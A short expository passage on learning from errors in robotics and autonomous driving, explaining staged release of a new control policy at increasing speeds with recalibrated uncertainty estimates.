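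Learning from errors is acceptable when each error does little harm, as when a slow warehouse robot brushes a padded shelf, but for a car at full speed the first informative error may be a collision. Engineers can release a new policy in stages, starting at low speed and recalibrating the uncertainty estimate before each increase. Each stage provides data close to the conditions of the next, but the first runs at every new speed still rely on an assumption about how quickly the errors can grow.
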